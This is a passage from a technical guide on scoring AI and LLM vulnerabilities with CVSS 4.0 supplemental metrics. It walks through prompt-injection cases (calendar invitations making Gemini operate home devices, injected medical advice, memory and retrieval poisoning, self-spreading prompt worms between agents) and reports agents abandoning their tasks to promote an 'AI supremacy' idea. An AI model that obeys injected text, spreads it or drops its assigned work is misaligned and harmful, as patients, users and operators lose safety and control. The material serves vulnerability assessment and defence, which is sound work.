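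FIRST allows extensions to cover such omissions. The User Guide mentions a proposal to derive a privacy rating from combinations of base and environmental metrics, and sets rules for such extensions. An extension must not change the existing metrics and formulas, and must put its new metrics in a separate group and publish them in a separate string. It may produce an adjusted score between 0 and 10. An organisation could use an extension to record how many people a leak affects and whether they are its customers or strangers. FIRST's CVSS group advises on extensions but does not officially approve them.

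## The Safety metric and physical harm

The hospital's score of 9.3 includes the loss of integrity from a changed medication order, but not the injury to a patient who then receives the wrong dose. CVSS 4.0 covers injury with its Safety metric, which has two forms that FIRST calls provider-assessed and consumer-assessed.

| | Supplemental label | Environmental value |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Provider | Consumer |
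| Entry in the vector string | S:P (Present), S:N (Negligible) or S:X (Not Defined) | MSI:S or MSA:S |
| When it applies | The product's intended use relates to safety | The way or place a customer deploys the product has safety implications |
| Effect on the score | None | Moves EQ4 to level 0, its most severe level |

MSI and MSA normally record losses of integrity and availability in subsequent systems, but they can also take the value Safety (S), which ranks above High. The hospital would use MSI:S for an attack that changes a dose and MSA:S for one that stops the assistant from passing on urgent test results.

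The environmental and supplemental safety ratings can differ. One sample vector string in FIRST's specification contains both MSA:S and S:N. The sample only illustrates the format, but the combination makes sense if a vendor expects minor injuries at worst and a customer has put the product somewhere more dangerous.

FIRST's Consumer Implementation Guide is less strict than the specification about who may add the supplemental label, and suggests that a healthcare provider might do so. The guide also recommends a separate process for handling flaws that affect human safety. A hospital could use S:P to trigger that process, but would still need MSI:S to change the score.

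The CVSS Safety metric covers only injuries that result from someone exploiting a flaw. This is much narrower than "AI safety", which usually covers everything from models that pursue unintended goals to models that help people build weapons. An ordinary coding error in an AI-controlled oven could qualify, but a jailbreak that defeats a model's "safety filter" usually doesn't, even if the finding is titled "safety bypass".

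### The injury threshold

FIRST takes its injury categories from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems.

| Category | Definition | Supplemental label | MSI:S or MSA:S allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | S:P | Yes |
| Critical | One death | S:P | Yes |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | S:P | Yes |
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | S:N | No |

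The threshold is therefore a major injury to one person, which the standard confusingly calls Marginal. CVSS makes no distinctions above that threshold, so a flaw that could break one patient's hip gets the same value as one that could kill everybody on the ward. Minor burns are rated Negligible even if a flaw could cause a thousand of them.

A vulnerability rated S:N could still hurt someone, and a missing label means only that the vendor hasn't given a rating. CERT/CC's *Safety* describes the label as covering harm to "humans or the environment", but FIRST's definition mentions only people. A sewage spill that injured nobody would count only under CERT/CC's wording.

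### The hospital's score with Safety

The hospital has already replaced the vendor's VI:N with MVI:H. Adding MSI:S changes the MacroVector from 000200 to 000000 and raises the score to 10.0.

Safety makes more difference if the hospital draws the boundary of the vulnerable system more narrowly.

| What the hospital places outside the vulnerable system | Without Safety | With MSI:S |
|---|---|---|
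| Nothing | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| The ordering system | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| The ordering system and the documents | 7.8 | 9.0 |

Safety raises the score by only 0.7 in the first row because the score was already close to the maximum. With Exploit Maturity set to Unreported (E:U), Safety would raise the score from 8.0 to 9.4.

For an agent with all six impacts at High, the score is 10.0 with or without Safety. FIRST tells consumers to set Safety anyway, so that it appears in the vector string. But MSI can hold only one value, so once the hospital enters MSI:S, the string no longer shows how badly the attack would damage the ordering system's own data.

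### Why a model vendor can rarely fill in the label

A general-purpose language model has no intended use related to safety. Its developer sells it to the document assistant's vendor, which sells the assistant to the hospital, and the hospital connects the assistant to medication orders. In *Safety Impact*, part of its SSVC method, CERT/CC expects suppliers to know how customers commonly use their software about one step down the supply chain. The assistant's vendor may well know that hospitals are among its customers, but the model's developer is two steps away from the hospital.

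Leaving the Safety metric undefined is the most honest choice for most findings in general-purpose models. The developer could instead assume the worst, following CERT/CC's advice that the combined rating for software with many uses should be no lower than the most severe credible impact. But nearly every injection finding in a popular model would then be S:P, because some customer has probably connected the model to something dangerous, and the label would be useless for telling findings apart. S:N would be worse, because the hospital would take it to mean that a changed prescription could cause only minor injuries.

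A vendor that sells a model specifically for prescribing can't claim not to know how it will be used. CERT/CC also says that contractual or legal responsibility for safe operation overrides its one-step rule. Makers of medical devices are better placed to judge injuries because each device has a known purpose. The FDA, which regulates these devices in the United States, has qualified a rubric for scoring their flaws with CVSS. The rubric's sponsor first piloted it with two makers of infusion pumps.

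The hospital won't find either form of Safety in NVD's assessments, which cover only base metrics. It has to make the judgment itself.

### An impact on integrity or availability

Under FIRST's rules, the environmental value applies only if the flaw affects the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system and the resulting injury is predictable.

The first condition excludes leaks. Suppose the hospital's assistant reveals a patient's new address to a violent former partner. The patient could be killed, but the leak affects only confidentiality, and MSC has no Safety value. The same applies when a prompt makes a poorly secured system list all patients diagnosed with HIV, an example from *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*.

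The condition also refers to the vulnerable system. If a hospital places its ordering system outside that system's boundary, an attack that changes an order may leave the assistant's own data intact. Under a strict reading, the hospital then cannot use MSI:S and is left with a score of 9.2 or 7.8.

FIRST is unlikely to have intended this. SecurityWeek reported that FIRST presented Safety as a way to make CVSS more applicable to industrial control systems and connected devices. In those settings, the machine that injures somebody is often separate from the computer with the flaw. Treating the ordering system as part of the vulnerable system avoids the problem.

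The scoring formula does not require a loss of integrity or availability to justify a Safety value. A finding with no impact of any kind, in a product that acts only when a user asks, scores 0.0, but adding MSI:S raises the score to 7.9. Reviewers who see MSI:S or MSA:S in a vector should check the other impact metrics first.

### When an injury is predictable

FIRST does not say how probable an injury must be to count as predictable, but CERT/CC lists things to find out, including what operators can do to compensate for the failure and whether backup measures work.

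At the hospital, the pharmacist is probably the most important backup. If a pharmacist checks every order against the patient's record before anyone dispenses the drug, the hospital could argue that a changed order would not predictably hurt anyone, which would bring its score back down to 9.3. Before making that argument, the hospital should confirm that the pharmacist's copy of the record doesn't come from the same assistant, and that the check catches plausible wrong doses as well as absurd ones.

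On CERT/CC's own scale, a flaw is Marginal if operators can keep the system safe only with their full attention and effort, even when nobody gets hurt. FIRST borrows only the injury definitions, so its metric doesn't cover near misses.

Applied to AI findings, the two conditions give the following results.

| Finding | Integrity or availability impact | Predictable major injury | Does Safety apply? |
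|---|---|---|---|
| Injected medication order | Yes | Yes, without an independent check | Yes |
| Injected robot command | Yes | If the robot is powerful and works near people | In some deployments |
| Injected smart-home command | Yes | Seldom | Rarely |
| Injected medical advice | Only if false output counts | Depends on the drug and the reader | Depends on the reading of integrity |
| Injected message encouraging self-harm | Only if false output counts | Perhaps, in a service for people in crisis | Depends on the reading of integrity |
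| Chatbot that encourages self-harm with no attacker involved | No | Possibly | No |

### Smart homes and robots

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that an injected instruction can operate household equipment. They sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the titles. Google's Gemini assistant read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then typed "thanks", Gemini turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation.

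The delay helped the attack bypass one of Google's protections. Only Gemini's main model may start its specialised agents, so the calendar agent could not call the home-control agent directly. But the calendar agent passed its output to the main model, and the planted instruction stayed in the conversation until the user's next message.

These were filmed demonstrations, so they show that the attacks worked but not how often. The attacks easily meet the integrity condition, because the attacker changed the state of equipment without permission. It is much more doubtful that they would injure anyone. Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact as moderate for the boiler and the lights, and as severe for the windows, because a burglar could climb in. They reserved their top safety level for threats to life, such as taking over a moving car, and none of their 14 attack scenarios reached it.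 They did rate the overall risk of the windows attack as critical, but for privacy reasons, since somebody could photograph the occupant.

By FIRST's standard, switching on a light will not predictably cause a major injury. An open window usually won't either, because the harm depends on a burglar. A care home that locks its upstairs windows so that confused residents can't fall out might decide differently. If it rated the loss of control as a High integrity impact, the vulnerability would score 7.1 without Safety and 9.2 with it, assuming a user must first ask about the calendar.

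Google responded to the research by adding confirmations for sensitive actions, among other defences. Nassi and colleagues estimated that their own proposed defences, which also included confirmations, would reduce the likelihood of such attacks from very likely to unlikely, though they did not test this. In the care home example, adding a confirmation changes User Interaction from Passive to Active, but the CVSS score is still 9.2 after rounding.

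Robots are a clearer case. Suppose a warehouse robot takes its tasks from a language model, and an instruction hidden in a delivery note can send it at full speed into an aisle where people work. A major injury is predictable, so the warehouse should set MSI:S. If the same robot works inside a locked cage and stops whenever the door opens, the warehouse has good reason not to. The same flaw in a toy robot would be rated Negligible. The warehouse robot's maker knows how hard it can hit someone but not where people stand in the warehouse.

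### Altered medical advice

Injected medical advice changes only what somebody reads, unlike an injected medication order, which changes a record. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested injected advice in simulated conversations between patients and three lightweight commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each three times per model, both with and without an injection, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

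Each conversation had six turns, and the researchers added the injection to the patient's message in the third. For milder cases, the injection steered the model towards an unsuitable treatment that seemed to fit the patient. For the most dangerous cases, it supplied fabricated research or clinical guidelines. By the fourth turn, the model had given the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 per cent), compared with 4 of the controls. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice remained at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

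In October 2025, the researchers tested one of the worst scenarios by trying to make three flagship models recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack succeeded in all five runs against GPT-5, all five against Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the control runs produced the recommendation.

Five runs per model is a small sample, and developers have since released models that resist some other injections much better. The attack method is a bigger limitation. In the flagship test, malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control of the browser could skip the model and display false advice on the page. The experiment is good evidence that these models would repeat fabricated medical research, but weaker evidence that an outsider could get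 that research to the models.

Whether such a finding can have a Safety value depends first on what counts as an integrity impact, the same choice as for the website assistant's false answers. If only altered data counts, the score is 0.0. On the broader reading, false advice counts too. The following scores apply if a user has to ask the question and the attack affects nothing else.

| Integrity impact of the false advice | Without Safety | With MSI:S |
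|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | Not permitted |
| Low | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| High | 7.1 | 9.2 |

The score can range from 0.0 to 9.2 depending only on how the scorer answers two questions that FIRST leaves partly open. The broader reading of integrity is better for a medical product because people use the product for its advice. FIRST's High integrity requirement for data used in health decisions would also make little sense if false answers had no effect on integrity.

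The injury still has to be predictable, which depends on more than how harmful the advice is. A patient can't easily get thalidomide without a prescription, so a doctor or pharmacist has a chance to intervene, but many patients can buy ibuprofen themselves. The attack prompts in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) include an order to add ibuprofen and warfarin to the answer no matter what. Warfarin thins the blood, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. A patient already on warfarin could follow that advice and be seriously harmed without anyone else seeing the advice.

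At the other extreme, Lee and colleagues rated recommending red ginseng for diabetes and high blood pressure as moderate harm, because an ineffective treatment could delay proper care. All 27 attacks at the moderate level succeeded. A long enough delay could lead to a major injury, but it is hard to call that injury predictable from one conversation.

Advice to professionals needs a similar check. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) considers how instructions hidden in images or their metadata could influence a model that helps doctors interpret scans. If a radiologist reads every scan independently, a manipulated answer is less likely to hurt the patient. If the hospital uses the model to decide which scans a radiologist sees first, nobody may notice the error until the delay has harmed the patient.

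### Self-harm and psychological injury

Nassi and colleagues also used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant read out a false diagnosis and a message urging the user to commit suicide. They rated the safety impact as moderate, the same rating they gave to turning on the boiler, because their scale treats a significant effect on mental health as moderate.

The physical results of self-harm fit the IEC 61508 categories that CVSS uses. One death is Critical, and a serious but survivable injury is Marginal. The two conditions are harder to meet. The spoken message counts as an integrity impact only on the broader reading, and most people who hear abuse from a calendar assistant will not injure themselves. A crisis line that uses a chatbot to talk to suicidal callers has a far stronger case for MSI:S, because it knows its callers are vulnerable.

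FIRST's definition of Safety covers people injured because somebody exploited a vulnerability. A chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm during a long conversation doesn't qualify, however serious the outcome, because no attacker is involved. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get self-harm instructions for their own use has arguably exploited something, but this doesn't qualify either, because the user hasn't altered anyone's data or interrupted any service. Hateful or illegal output is excluded for the same reason.

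The Safety metric has no category for psychological injury that doesn't lead to physical harm. A scorer can't enter it as an ordinary impact on a subsequent system either. In its discussion of a web server crash, FIRST says that users are not part of such a system and treats the effect on them as secondary. The Safety metric is an exception, but only for injuries on the IEC 61508 scale.

CERT/CC includes psychological harm in its scale. Harm serious enough for counselling or therapy is Negligible when it affects multiple people, and Marginal when it is widespread across populations. CERT/CC describes the CVSS label as interchangeable with a simpler version of this scale, which would allow S:P for widespread psychological harm. FIRST's text doesn't support this use, since it refers only to injuries and gives no psychological examples.

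Even CERT/CC's broader scale does not cover psychological harm to one person. Its lowest psychological level requires harm to several people, so it would exclude a case in which an injected message leaves a single caller to the crisis line needing months of therapy. The crisis line would have to record that harm outside both schemes.

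## Automatable, Recovery and the other supplemental metrics

Safety is the only supplemental metric with an environmental counterpart that changes the score. If the document assistant's vendor filled in the other five (Automatable, Recovery, Value Density, Vulnerability Response Effort and Provider Urgency), the vector might end with `/AU:Y/R:A/V:C/RE:M/U:Amber`. These labels can help a customer choose between findings with similar scores, as long as scorers interpret them the same way.

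### Two readings of Automatable

FIRST defines Automatable with the question "Can an attacker automate exploitation events for this vulnerability across multiple targets?" The answer is Yes only if attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of the "kill chain", a standard model of an intrusion. These steps are reconnaissance (finding targets), weaponisation (preparing the attack), delivery (getting it to the target) and exploitation (making it work).

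FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives an example of how each of the four steps might fail. Attackers may be unable to find vulnerable systems by searching the network, or a person may have to direct the weaponisation for each target. Common security settings may block the delivery channel, and protections that are on by default may make exploitation unreliable. FIRST expects a Yes for Automatable if the flaw lets an attacker run code or commands remotely without logging in, but still wants analysts to justify that answer for all four steps.

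The Automatable metric in CVSS 4.0 has the same name and meaning as one in CERT/CC's SSVC method. *Automatable (SSVC)* accepts a plausible sketch of each attack step as evidence and doesn't require working attack code. CERT/CC intends the two metrics to be interchangeable, but its *Correspondence between Automatable v2.0.0, Value Density v1.0.0, and CVSS v4* notes that neither metric's maintainers have promised to keep them that way.

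FIRST's Consumer Implementation Guide uses Automatable more narrowly than the specification does, to mark flaws that could enable self-propagating, or "wormable", attacks. The specification lists a wormable flaw only as an example of a Yes. Common AI findings receive different Automatable values under the two readings.

| Attack | Specification | Implementation Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Injection mailed to thousands of companies | Yes | Only if the assistant can pass it on to other assistants |
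| Injection tailored to one company's tools | No, if a person has to tailor it | No |
| Jailbreak that works in many products | Yes | No |

The mass mailing needs little reconnaissance, because the attacker can email every company and ignore those without the assistant. The same text works for every customer, and the assistant reads it without being asked. Spam filters may stop some of the mail, but an instruction hidden in an otherwise ordinary business email has a fair chance of getting through.

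The tailored attack requires the kind of human direction FIRST had in mind, because someone has to learn which expense system the company uses and write an instruction that calls it.

An attacker could use a script to copy a reusable jailbreak into any chatbot built on the same model. If the jailbreak works on only one provider's service, however, repeated uses all attack the same target, so "multiple targets" is hard to justify.

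The specification's reading works better for a label that the provider sets. A vendor can work out whether the same email would succeed against many customers, but it often can't tell whether the attack would spread, because each customer decides whether the assistant may send mail. Spreading also comes after the four steps that FIRST counts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a separate kill chain for prompt-based attacks, in which movement to other users and systems is the sixth stage.

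### An attack that works one time in ten

FIRST doesn't specify whether "reliably" applies to the whole campaign or to each attempt. If the mass-mailed injection works one time in ten, an attacker who reaches 10,000 companies that use the assistant can expect about 1,000 successes, even though the attack on any given company will probably fail.

SSVC's wording fits a campaign better than a single attempt, because the attacker must reliably automate "creating exploitation events", and a program that sends 10,000 such emails does that. Virulence, CERT/CC's predecessor to the metric, also fits a campaign better because it was about the speed of exploitation.

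FIRST's example of unreliable exploitation, which supports a No, is address space layout randomisation, a protection that moves a program's memory around so that the attacker has to guess locations. A wrong guess often crashes the program, which may alert the owner. A failed injection, however, usually produces an ordinary summary, and the attacker can send another email. Unreliability is therefore a much weaker reason for a No for an injection, and a scorer could reasonably combine AT:P, which lowers the score, with AU:Y.

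A model's training against injection is also a protection that is on by default. If it stops every unmodified injection, and the attacker has to find new wording for each customer, the vendor can justify setting Automatable to No. But customers of one product usually share one model, so wording that works at one company may work at the rest. Before choosing No, the vendor should try a successful injection on several differently configured copies of the product.

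### Prompts that spread by themselves

Researchers have known since 2024 that injected text can spread between AI assistants. In the Morris II study, Cohen and colleagues used a prompt that told an email assistant to copy the prompt into its output and carry out a harmful task. The assistant stored the incoming message, retrieved it later while drafting another email, and so passed the prompt to the next assistant.

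*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested this in a controlled system with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the infection would grow if each compromised assistant wrote more than five messages to people with equally vulnerable assistants, so an injection that usually fails can still be wormable. The experiment showed that such a worm was feasible, but nobody observed it spreading through public email.

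According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), Lee and Tiwari described a similar spread between agents that exchange messages while working together. Later research studied agents that keep files and run for long periods. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines self-propagating attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. OpenClaw agents have persistent configurations and can send messages across platforms. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that moves between several production agent frameworks through files, without human interaction.

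Some of these attacks don't depend on software copying text automatically. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested whether agents would adopt an idea and persuade others to adopt it. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one a system prompt that promoted an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. That agent could only send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

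Benign ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Ideas also spread much less easily when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to pass them on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited.

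Under the Implementation Guide's interpretation, the right value for the same product could change with its model, its connections or the attacker's message. A vendor that labels a finding wormable should state which model and permissions it assumed.

### CISA's labels for published AI flaws

CISA publishes SSVC decisions, which include an Automatable value, alongside many CVE records. The value isn't labeled as a CVSS metric, but it shows how analysts answer the same question for real AI products.

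GCVE lists Automatable as "yes" for EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists it as "no" for a flaw in a coding assistant. For two later flaws in Microsoft's assistants, CVE Program's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists "no" and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26164* lists "yes".

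| Flaw | Attack Vector (CVSS 3.1) | User Interaction (CVSS 3.1) | CISA: automatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Network | None | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio (CVE-2025-53773) | Local | Required | No |
| Microsoft Copilot (CVE-2026-26136) | Network | Required | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-26164) | Network | None | Yes |

In these four cases, the label matches User Interaction exactly. Four is a small sample, but Bitsight's *Do We Need Yet Another Vulnerability Scoring System* found a similar pattern across CISA's data. Of the flaws CISA labelled automatable, 95 per cent could be attacked over a network with no privileges and no user interaction. If analysts mostly derive the label from those base metrics, it adds little for a customer who already has the vector string.

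EchoLeak needed an employee to ask a routine question, but the attacker could still automate everything because employees ask such questions anyway. A vendor that rates User Interaction as Passive and sets Automatable to Yes (AU:Y) would tell the customer that a person has to do something, but the attacker doesn't have to arrange it.

CISA's decision on another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, published in March 2026, is harder to explain. The flaw's official description in GCVE (2026) has the same wording as EchoLeak's, an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. FIRST's rule of thumb for command injection suggests a yes for Automatable, but CISA chose no. The flaw may have needed user interaction or a particular setup, since the affected products include the Android app, but CISA published only the answer, not the step that failed.

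CISA's Automatable value of "no" for GitHub Copilot is also debatable. The record links to a report on Embrace The Red, the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger's *AgentHopper* describes a self-spreading proof of concept that exploited several coding agents through flaws their vendors have since patched. According to heise online's *39C3*, an instruction in a code repository took over a developer's agent, which copied the instruction into the developer's other repositories and published it from there.

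Rehberger's demonstration is plainly wormable, which FIRST gives as an example of Yes for Automatable. A rule that any user interaction means No would rate it No, because developers had to use their agents on the infected code. Developers routinely run coding agents on other people's code, so local access and user interaction are poor evidence that an attack on these agents can't be automated.

### When attackers have agents too

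FIRST's example of human direction assumes that tailoring an attack takes a person's time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports tests of a worm that tailors its own attacks. A language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor examined each machine, chose an attack and revised the attack if it failed. The worm ran on the machines it had taken over, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing.

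The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read the advisories for three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, and used them to exploit those flaws. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, which were conventional flaws rather than prompt injections, but the experiment shows that tailoring an attack to each target no longer requires a person.

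Real-world attackers have also begun to use agents. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about defending against such attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

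The NCSC's account is evidence of faster and cheaper attacks, not of tailored prompt injections in particular. Even so, a vendor should no longer set Automatable to No merely because an attacker would have to adapt the injected text to each company.

The label can still separate cases, but it now depends instead on obstacles that remain however capable the attacker's model is. An agent can write an instruction for an expense system in seconds once it knows that the company uses one, but it may have no way to learn this from outside, in which case reconnaissance fails. An assistant that reads only a shared staff drive is also hard to attack at scale, because the attacker has to get text onto each company's drive.

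CERT/CC tells analysts to judge plausible scenarios at the time of the analysis, so a No can go out of date. CISA's decisions are dated, but a CVSS vector string isn't. A customer who finds AU:N in an old advisory can't tell whether the vendor considered AI agents. The vendor should publish the date beside the vector, along with the attack step it judged attackers couldn't reliably automate. If nothing is known, CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* advises assuming yes. That is a safe default for a single finding, but a customer who applies it to every unlabelled AI flaw will end up with a list that marks almost everything as automatable.

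### Recovery when the service never stopped

FIRST defines Recovery as a system's resilience in recovering services "in terms of performance and availability" after an attack. Automatic means the service returns by itself, User means somebody has to intervene, and Irrecoverable means the user cannot restore it. These values work well for a crashed server, but an AI assistant often keeps running during an attack.

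| What the attack leaves behind | Effect on the service | Recovery value | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in one conversation, cleared when the session resets | Ends with the session | Automatic | None, if nothing leaked or changed |
| Instruction in long-term memory that diverts the assistant from its work | Continues in later sessions | User | Lost work until somebody removes the instruction |
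| Planted document in the retrieval store | Runs normally | Automatic, on a strict reading | Further leaks or false answers |
| Leaked documents | Runs normally | Automatic | The attacker keeps the copies |

The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues include clear cases of the second row. In one, agents abandoned their coding task to pursue the AI supremacy goal and wrote in their memory files that they belonged to a "sovereign network". Restarting such an agent clears its conversation but not its files. The researchers also wiped the context of a chain of agents between sessions, but ideas still spread because the agents had written them into memory and configuration files.

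These agents had stopped doing their tasks, and a restart would not reliably fix them, so R:U is correct. Recovery could also take more than one deletion, because if an operator cleans one agent's memory while other agents remain infected, those agents can message it again.

The Recovery value is less clear if a poisoned memory leaves the agent's normal work intact. An assistant might summarise email correctly while sending a copy of every invoice to a stranger. Its performance and availability haven't suffered, so a strict scorer would choose Automatic, even though the theft will continue until somebody finds the poisoned entry. Later harm also can't be judged from the first theft. Schneier on Security describes attacks in which the planted instruction makes the assistant fetch new commands from the internet, so the attacker can change the attack's purpose after the infection.

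A poisoned retrieval store has the same problem. In the Morris II study, the stored email kept the attack going. Deleting the message from the inbox may leave a copy in the assistant's index, which the assistant will keep retrieving whenever a question matches. A scorer could argue for User if the planted text makes answers wrong, because a question-answering service that gives false answers is not performing properly. But FIRST pairs performance with availability, which suggests that it means speed and capacity rather than accuracy.

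Recovery is most misleading for a data leak. The assistant works again immediately, or never stopped, so its Recovery value is Automatic (R:A), but restoring the assistant doesn't take the documents back from the attacker. A manager who sees R:A may think the incident is over when the office still has to change the leaked passwords and warn the people named in the files.

The Consumer Implementation Guide comes closer to what such a manager wants to know. It suggests a separate process for flaws that "cause permanent damage or extreme recovery costs", and on that reading a leak would be Irrecoverable. Almost every serious leak would then have the same Recovery value as an attack that permanently destroys a device. Following the specification keeps the value comparable across products. The vendor can state in the advisory what persists and how to remove it. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft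 manual also adds a label for persistence.

The Recovery metric has another gap for hosted products. If only the vendor can delete entries from the assistant's memory, a diverted assistant is literally "irrecoverable by the user", even though the vendor might repair it in an hour. A vendor that chooses R:I for this reason should say so, or customers may assume they have lost the service for good.

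### Value Density

Value Density describes how much an attacker gains control of in one successful attack. FIRST gives a single email client as an example of Diffuse value and a central email server as an example of Concentrated value. The User Guide suggests that an encrypted messaging app may have Concentrated value if its messages are uniquely useful to the police, so the amount of data isn't decisive.

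Value Density can separate findings that have the same score. A flaw in an agent that can read one confidential folder and a flaw in one that can read all of a company's mail both score 8.7, but the first would usually be V:D and the second V:C. SSVC also combines Value Density with Automatable to judge a flaw's utility to attackers, so an injection that attackers can mail in bulk to assistants with company-wide access would rank high.

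The provider assigns Value Density, but the customer decides what the assistant can read. CERT/CC says that Value Density should always be answerable. This is true of a mail server but not of a general-purpose assistant, because one attack may reach a single mailbox or all of them, depending on whose permissions the assistant uses. The provider could publish V:D (diffuse) for the default setup and tell customers when to use V:C (concentrated) instead.

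### Response Effort without a patch

Vulnerability Response Effort describes how hard it is for a customer to make an initial response. Low covers configuration changes and vendor guidance, Moderate covers simple updates or disabling part of a system, and High covers difficult upgrades or replacing hardware. FIRST tells scorers to use the quickest available response.

The quickest response to a prompt injection may reduce the flaw without removing it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's system prompt made the agent almost totally immune to the ideas they tested. Adding a sentence to a configuration rates as low response effort (RE:L), even though an attacker might later find an idea that gets past the warning. The rating measures the effort of the first response, not how well it works or how often the customer must repeat it after a model update.

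The office could instead stop its assistant from reading email sent by outsiders. That response is probably Moderate, because it disables part of the system. But FIRST describes Moderate responses as having minimal service impact, which wouldn't be true if the office bought the assistant mainly to read such email, while its examples of High effort are mostly about hardware and risky upgrades. A vendor that can only offer mitigations should list what protection each one gives and which functions it removes, because customers cannot tell from one RE value whether the low-effort response is enough.

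There is also no value for a flaw that needs no customer response. In its advisory for CVE-2026-24301, a 2026 Copilot flaw, Microsoft says customers don't have to do anything to resolve it. Low is the nearest value, but it implies that customers have a small task to perform. Not Defined is also wrong, because it means nobody has evaluated the metric.

### Provider Urgency

Provider Urgency is the provider's own opinion of how urgent a vulnerability is, given as Red, Amber, Green or Clear, from most to least urgent. Anyone in the supply chain may set it, but FIRST considers the last provider before the customer best placed to do so. For the hospital, that is the document assistant's vendor, not the developer of the underlying model.

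FIRST warns customers not to base decisions on this label alone. A low urgency may mean only that the provider no longer supports the product. AI vendors have a similar reason to understate the urgency of an injection flaw if they have no patch to ship. A vendor can also rate a hosted flaw Clear after fixing it, even if customers still need to search their logs for an earlier leak, as with EchoLeak.

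## Jailbreaks that produce harmful content without breaching a system

Provider Urgency and the other supplemental labels never change a score, so they can't help with a finding that scores 0.0. Many jailbreaks do. Suppose a visitor to the public website gets the document assistant to write a racist poem, then posts a screenshot. The website's owner may spend a week apologising and the vendor may label the finding Red, but a strict scorer has no damage to enter in the vector. The five metrics for how the attack works keep the values the vendor gave the document assistant's leak, and all six impact metrics are None.

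The poem is an example of content harm, which is harm caused by a model's output without a breach of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### Why the strict score is 0.0

The visitor who jailbroke the assistant into writing an insulting poem learned nothing secret, because the model made the poem up. The jailbreak changed no stored pages, and the assistant went on answering other visitors. The poem hurt the people it insulted, but FIRST doesn't count people as part of a system.

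On this reading, the owner can't raise the score with the security requirements either, because they only weight a loss that the impact metrics already record. The Safety metric doesn't help, because it also requires a loss of integrity or availability.

How harmful the output is doesn't affect the score. A jailbreak that extracts usable instructions for a chemical weapon has the same vector as the poem, and so the same score.

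The 0.0 score is accurate for the website's security, but it causes problems when used as the severity of the whole finding. Bug bounty programmes do this when they tie payment to the CVSS rating. A researcher who reports the chemical weapon jailbreak to such a programme earns nothing, and so has a reason to argue that some system lost its integrity.

### Whether bypassing a safeguard is a loss of integrity

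That argument has some merit. FIRST's definition of integrity mentions trustworthiness, and a model that ignores its owner's rules is less trustworthy. FIRST also identifies a system by its security policies, and a rule about what to refuse is arguably one of them. Finally, an owner who takes the assistant offline because of the poem has had to act, and a score of 0.0 is supposed to mean that no action is needed.

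The main problem with the argument is that it treats evading a defence as a loss of integrity. CVSS records evasion under Attack Complexity and uses the impact metrics for what the attacker gains by it. By that reasoning, any flaw that gets an attacker past a login page would have an integrity impact, even if the attacker could then only read files. Veracity is also a poor fit, because instructions for a weapon are dangerous when they are accurate. The output also goes only to the person who asked for it, unlike the false answers from a planted comment.

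The strict reading is therefore better, but FIRST's wording is loose enough that a deployer could enter MVI:L or MVI:H. If they do, the score also depends on Exploit Maturity. For a jailbreak, the prompt is the exploit, so posting a working prompt publishes a proof of concept.

| Integrity value | Known attacks, or metric unset | Prompt public, no known attacks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVI:N | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
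| MVI:L | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| MVI:H | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

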